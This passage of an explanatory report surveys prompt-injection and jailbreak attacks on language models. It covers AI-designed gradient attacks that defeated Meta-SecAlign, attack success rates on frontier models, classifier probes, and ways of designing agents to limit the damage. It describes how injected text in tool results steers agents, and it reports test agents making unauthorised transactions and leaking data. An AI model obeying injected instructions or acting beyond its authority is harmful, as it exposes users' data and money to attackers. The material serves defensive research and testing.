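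Against the 70-billion-parameter model, the best algorithms designed by Claude and by Kimi each succeeded on all 50 instructions. An algorithm designed by GPT-5.5 succeeded on 92%, and the best earlier automated method, with its settings tuned, on 82%. Against the 8-billion-parameter version, Kimi's algorithm succeeded on 92% and Claude's on 84%. Attacks on the smaller model were allowed only a tenth as much computation, so these lower rates don't necessarily mean it is more robust.

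The attacker needed the model's weights to compute gradients, and only the developer has those for a closed model. The target output was also a single harmless word. Making an agent call a payment tool with the right account number and amount would be harder, although Geiping and colleagues did something similar when they made Llama 2 send its system prompt through a simulated email tool. The result still weakens the case for relying on this kind of training alone, especially since nobody had adapted the algorithms to Meta-SecAlign or to prompt injection.

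The older method's 82% is in some ways more sobering, because that method didn't need an AI-designed algorithm. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks adapted to a defence succeed far more often than those in fixed tests. *Claudini* proposes that developers test any new defence against agent-designed attacks before claiming it is robust.

### Classifiers around the model

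Another approach leaves the model unchanged and adds a separate program to check its inputs or outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) describes two such checks for agents. Probes inspect tool results, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on them, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, such as sending private files to a stranger.

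Two checks are most useful when they fail on different attacks. Suppose each misses one attack in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both. If they always miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets through. In Anthropic's design, one check examines incoming data and the other examines outgoing actions, which is meant to keep their mistakes separate.

In Anthropic's coding tests, the probes cut the share of successful attempts on Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. On Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the share fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. At such low rates, a few chance successes can produce differences like these, so the benefit of the probes for Mythos 5 is uncertain.

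Classifiers miss some attacks and block some legitimate work. For Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks in cybersecurity, which blocks more legitimate work, while it worked on reducing false alarms. Checks can also use a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misbehaviour, and says this takes a significant amount of computing power.

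A classifier is usually a neural network too, and has its own weaknesses. *Claudini* reports that when attackers had access to the weights of an open safety classifier, agent-designed algorithms defeated it more often than older ones did.

### Prompt injection on frontier models

Developers now publish figures for attacks on their newest models, and most of these figures concern prompt injection. In the public contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The contest has since become the basis for a standard test, which the security company Gray Swan built with government institutes in Britain and the United States and several AI developers. The version Anthropic used has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the builders chose because they worked on many models. The next table shows how often an attacker would succeed with one attempt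 and within 15. A dash means Anthropic gives no figure in its text.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

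Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had such safeguards. If this difference favours anyone, it should favour Anthropic's competitors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested, but its results aren't comparable because contestants had written some of the attacks while attacking that model.

Calculations that treat attempts as independent overestimate how much an attacker gains by repeating them. A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, which would give an attacker a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts, but the measured figure is 20.0%. Some scenarios are probably much easier than others, so an attacker who has failed several times is likely to be working on a hard one.

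OpenAI reports that 8.5% of attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra is much harder to attack than Sol. Astra's result cannot be ranked against those of Sonnet 5 and Muse Spark in the table, because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 attacks. The difference between sets can be large, since Sol's rate was 20.0% on the table's set and 27.0% on OpenAI's. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

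These attacks predate the newest models. A determined attacker would study the model and adjust, so Anthropic also ran tests with attackers that improve through practice. For coding and computer use, it gave 200 attempts at each scenario to Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. The browser tests used attacks from professional testers, with 10 attempts at each scenario. All the figures below are for models that reason before they act.

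| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding: scenarios | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use: attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Computer use: scenarios | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser: attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser: scenarios | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

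The scenario rows count the scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. For coding, the 0.56% success rate amounts to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios. For computer use, about 15 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario, where the success rate was around 7.5%. The average would understate the risk for a company whose agent works in a setting like that one.

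In the coding tests, Shade had already practised the same scenarios on older models, so its attacks on Opus 5 partly measure transfer. In the computer-use tests, it practised directly on the test cases. Anthropic calls this deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real attacker would not know the exact set-up and might be noticed after many failed attempts.

A model's resistance to attacks in one setting is a poor guide to its resistance in another. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models on the Gray Swan attacks, yet without safeguards 29.7% of browser attacks on it succeeded, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, no browser attack succeeded on Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because a safeguard that failed in 2% of comparable scenarios would still show no failures in a test of 129 scenarios about once in 14 tries.

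Later releases seem to have continued the improvement. On 1 September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the Gray Swan test. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test the company reported. But Anthropic warns that Opus 5.5 is in some respects more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A model can therefore get better at resisting prompt injection without getting better at refusing malicious requests from its user. Anthropic has since replaced its top models, announcing the new versions on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

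### Readable attacks and optimised ones

The automated attackers in these frontier tests, Shade and GPT-Red, try prompts and learn from the replies. None of the frontier results comes from a search like GCG. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions strings optimised with the gradients of the model under test when describing its prompt-injection tests.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers or developers tested it |
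|---|---|---|
| Written by people | The model's replies | Public contest, Gray Swan test, Anthropic's browser tests |
| Written by AI attackers | The model's replies and many attempts | Shade on Claude, GPT-Red on OpenAI's models |
| Optimised on another model | Weights of a similar open model | Zou and colleagues on 2023 models, Eddoubi and colleagues on open models |
| Optimised on the model itself | The model's own weights | Open models such as Llama 2 and Meta-SecAlign |

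It makes sense for developers to concentrate on readable attacks, because outsiders can use them today and they transfer well. The Gray Swan test yielded more than a thousand that worked on many models. A readable instruction relies on its meaning, which different models interpret similarly, whereas a GCG string depends on details of one model's weights and tokenizer. This dependence may explain why GCG strings so often fail on other models.

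Opus 5's 0.2% and Meta-SecAlign's 100% measure different things, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell how Opus 5 would do against an optimiser with full access to it. Developers have that access to their own models and could run the test themselves. It would show what might happen if someone stole the weights, and whether training on readable attacks also protects against unreadable ones. Until then, the published rates are good evidence of progress against the attacks people can currently mount, but very little evidence that optimised strings no longer exist for these models.

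### Designing for a model that can be fooled

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the defences of its browser agent Atlas and said that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Google describes its strategy for Gemini as defence in depth, which combines adversarial training with other protections. Developers who build products on these models have to assume that some attacks will succeed, and set limits in advance on the harm they can do.

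A sound rule is to treat anything a model writes after reading untrusted material as untrusted. If an agent reads an invoice and returns the account number to pay, whoever wrote the invoice could have chosen that number. The payment software should compare it with the number already on file for that supplier, as it would if the supplier had typed it into a web form. The same applies when the output is a link, a database command or a message to another agent. Passing the text through a second model doesn't make it trustworthy, because an attacker can write instructions for that model as well.

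The other main protection is to limit what the agent can do. Anthropic considers injections especially dangerous when a model can both see private data and act on the user's behalf, since an attacker can then make it send the data out. The email assistant that Geiping and colleagues imagined could do both, and could also delete the evidence. An assistant that only summarises messages doesn't need to send or delete anything. If it has to send replies, the software could restrict it to people the user has written to before, and keep deleted messages for a month. A successful injection could still produce a misleading summary, but it couldn't forward the inbox to a stranger or permanently erase what it had done.

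An agent can ask the user before taking actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to do this, such as before some purchases and messages. It tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results concern mistakes in general and not only injections. With the policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

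The policy is itself text that the model has to follow, so an attack that overrides the model's other instructions might override this one too. Ordinary software can enforce the important limits more firmly. For example, a payment system can refuse any transfer above $100 without a code from the user's phone, no matter what the model has read. People get used to approving requests without reading them, which is a reason to ask rarely and to show exactly what the agent is about to do.

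Such limits make agents less useful. An assistant that can write only to known addresses can't answer a new customer without help, and one that needs a code for every large payment can't settle the month's invoices overnight. How much inconvenience is worth accepting depends on what the agent can access. A wrong summary of a public web page does little damage, so a low attack success rate may be acceptable. An agent with access to a company's bank account needs firm limits even if attacks succeed only once in 500 attempts.
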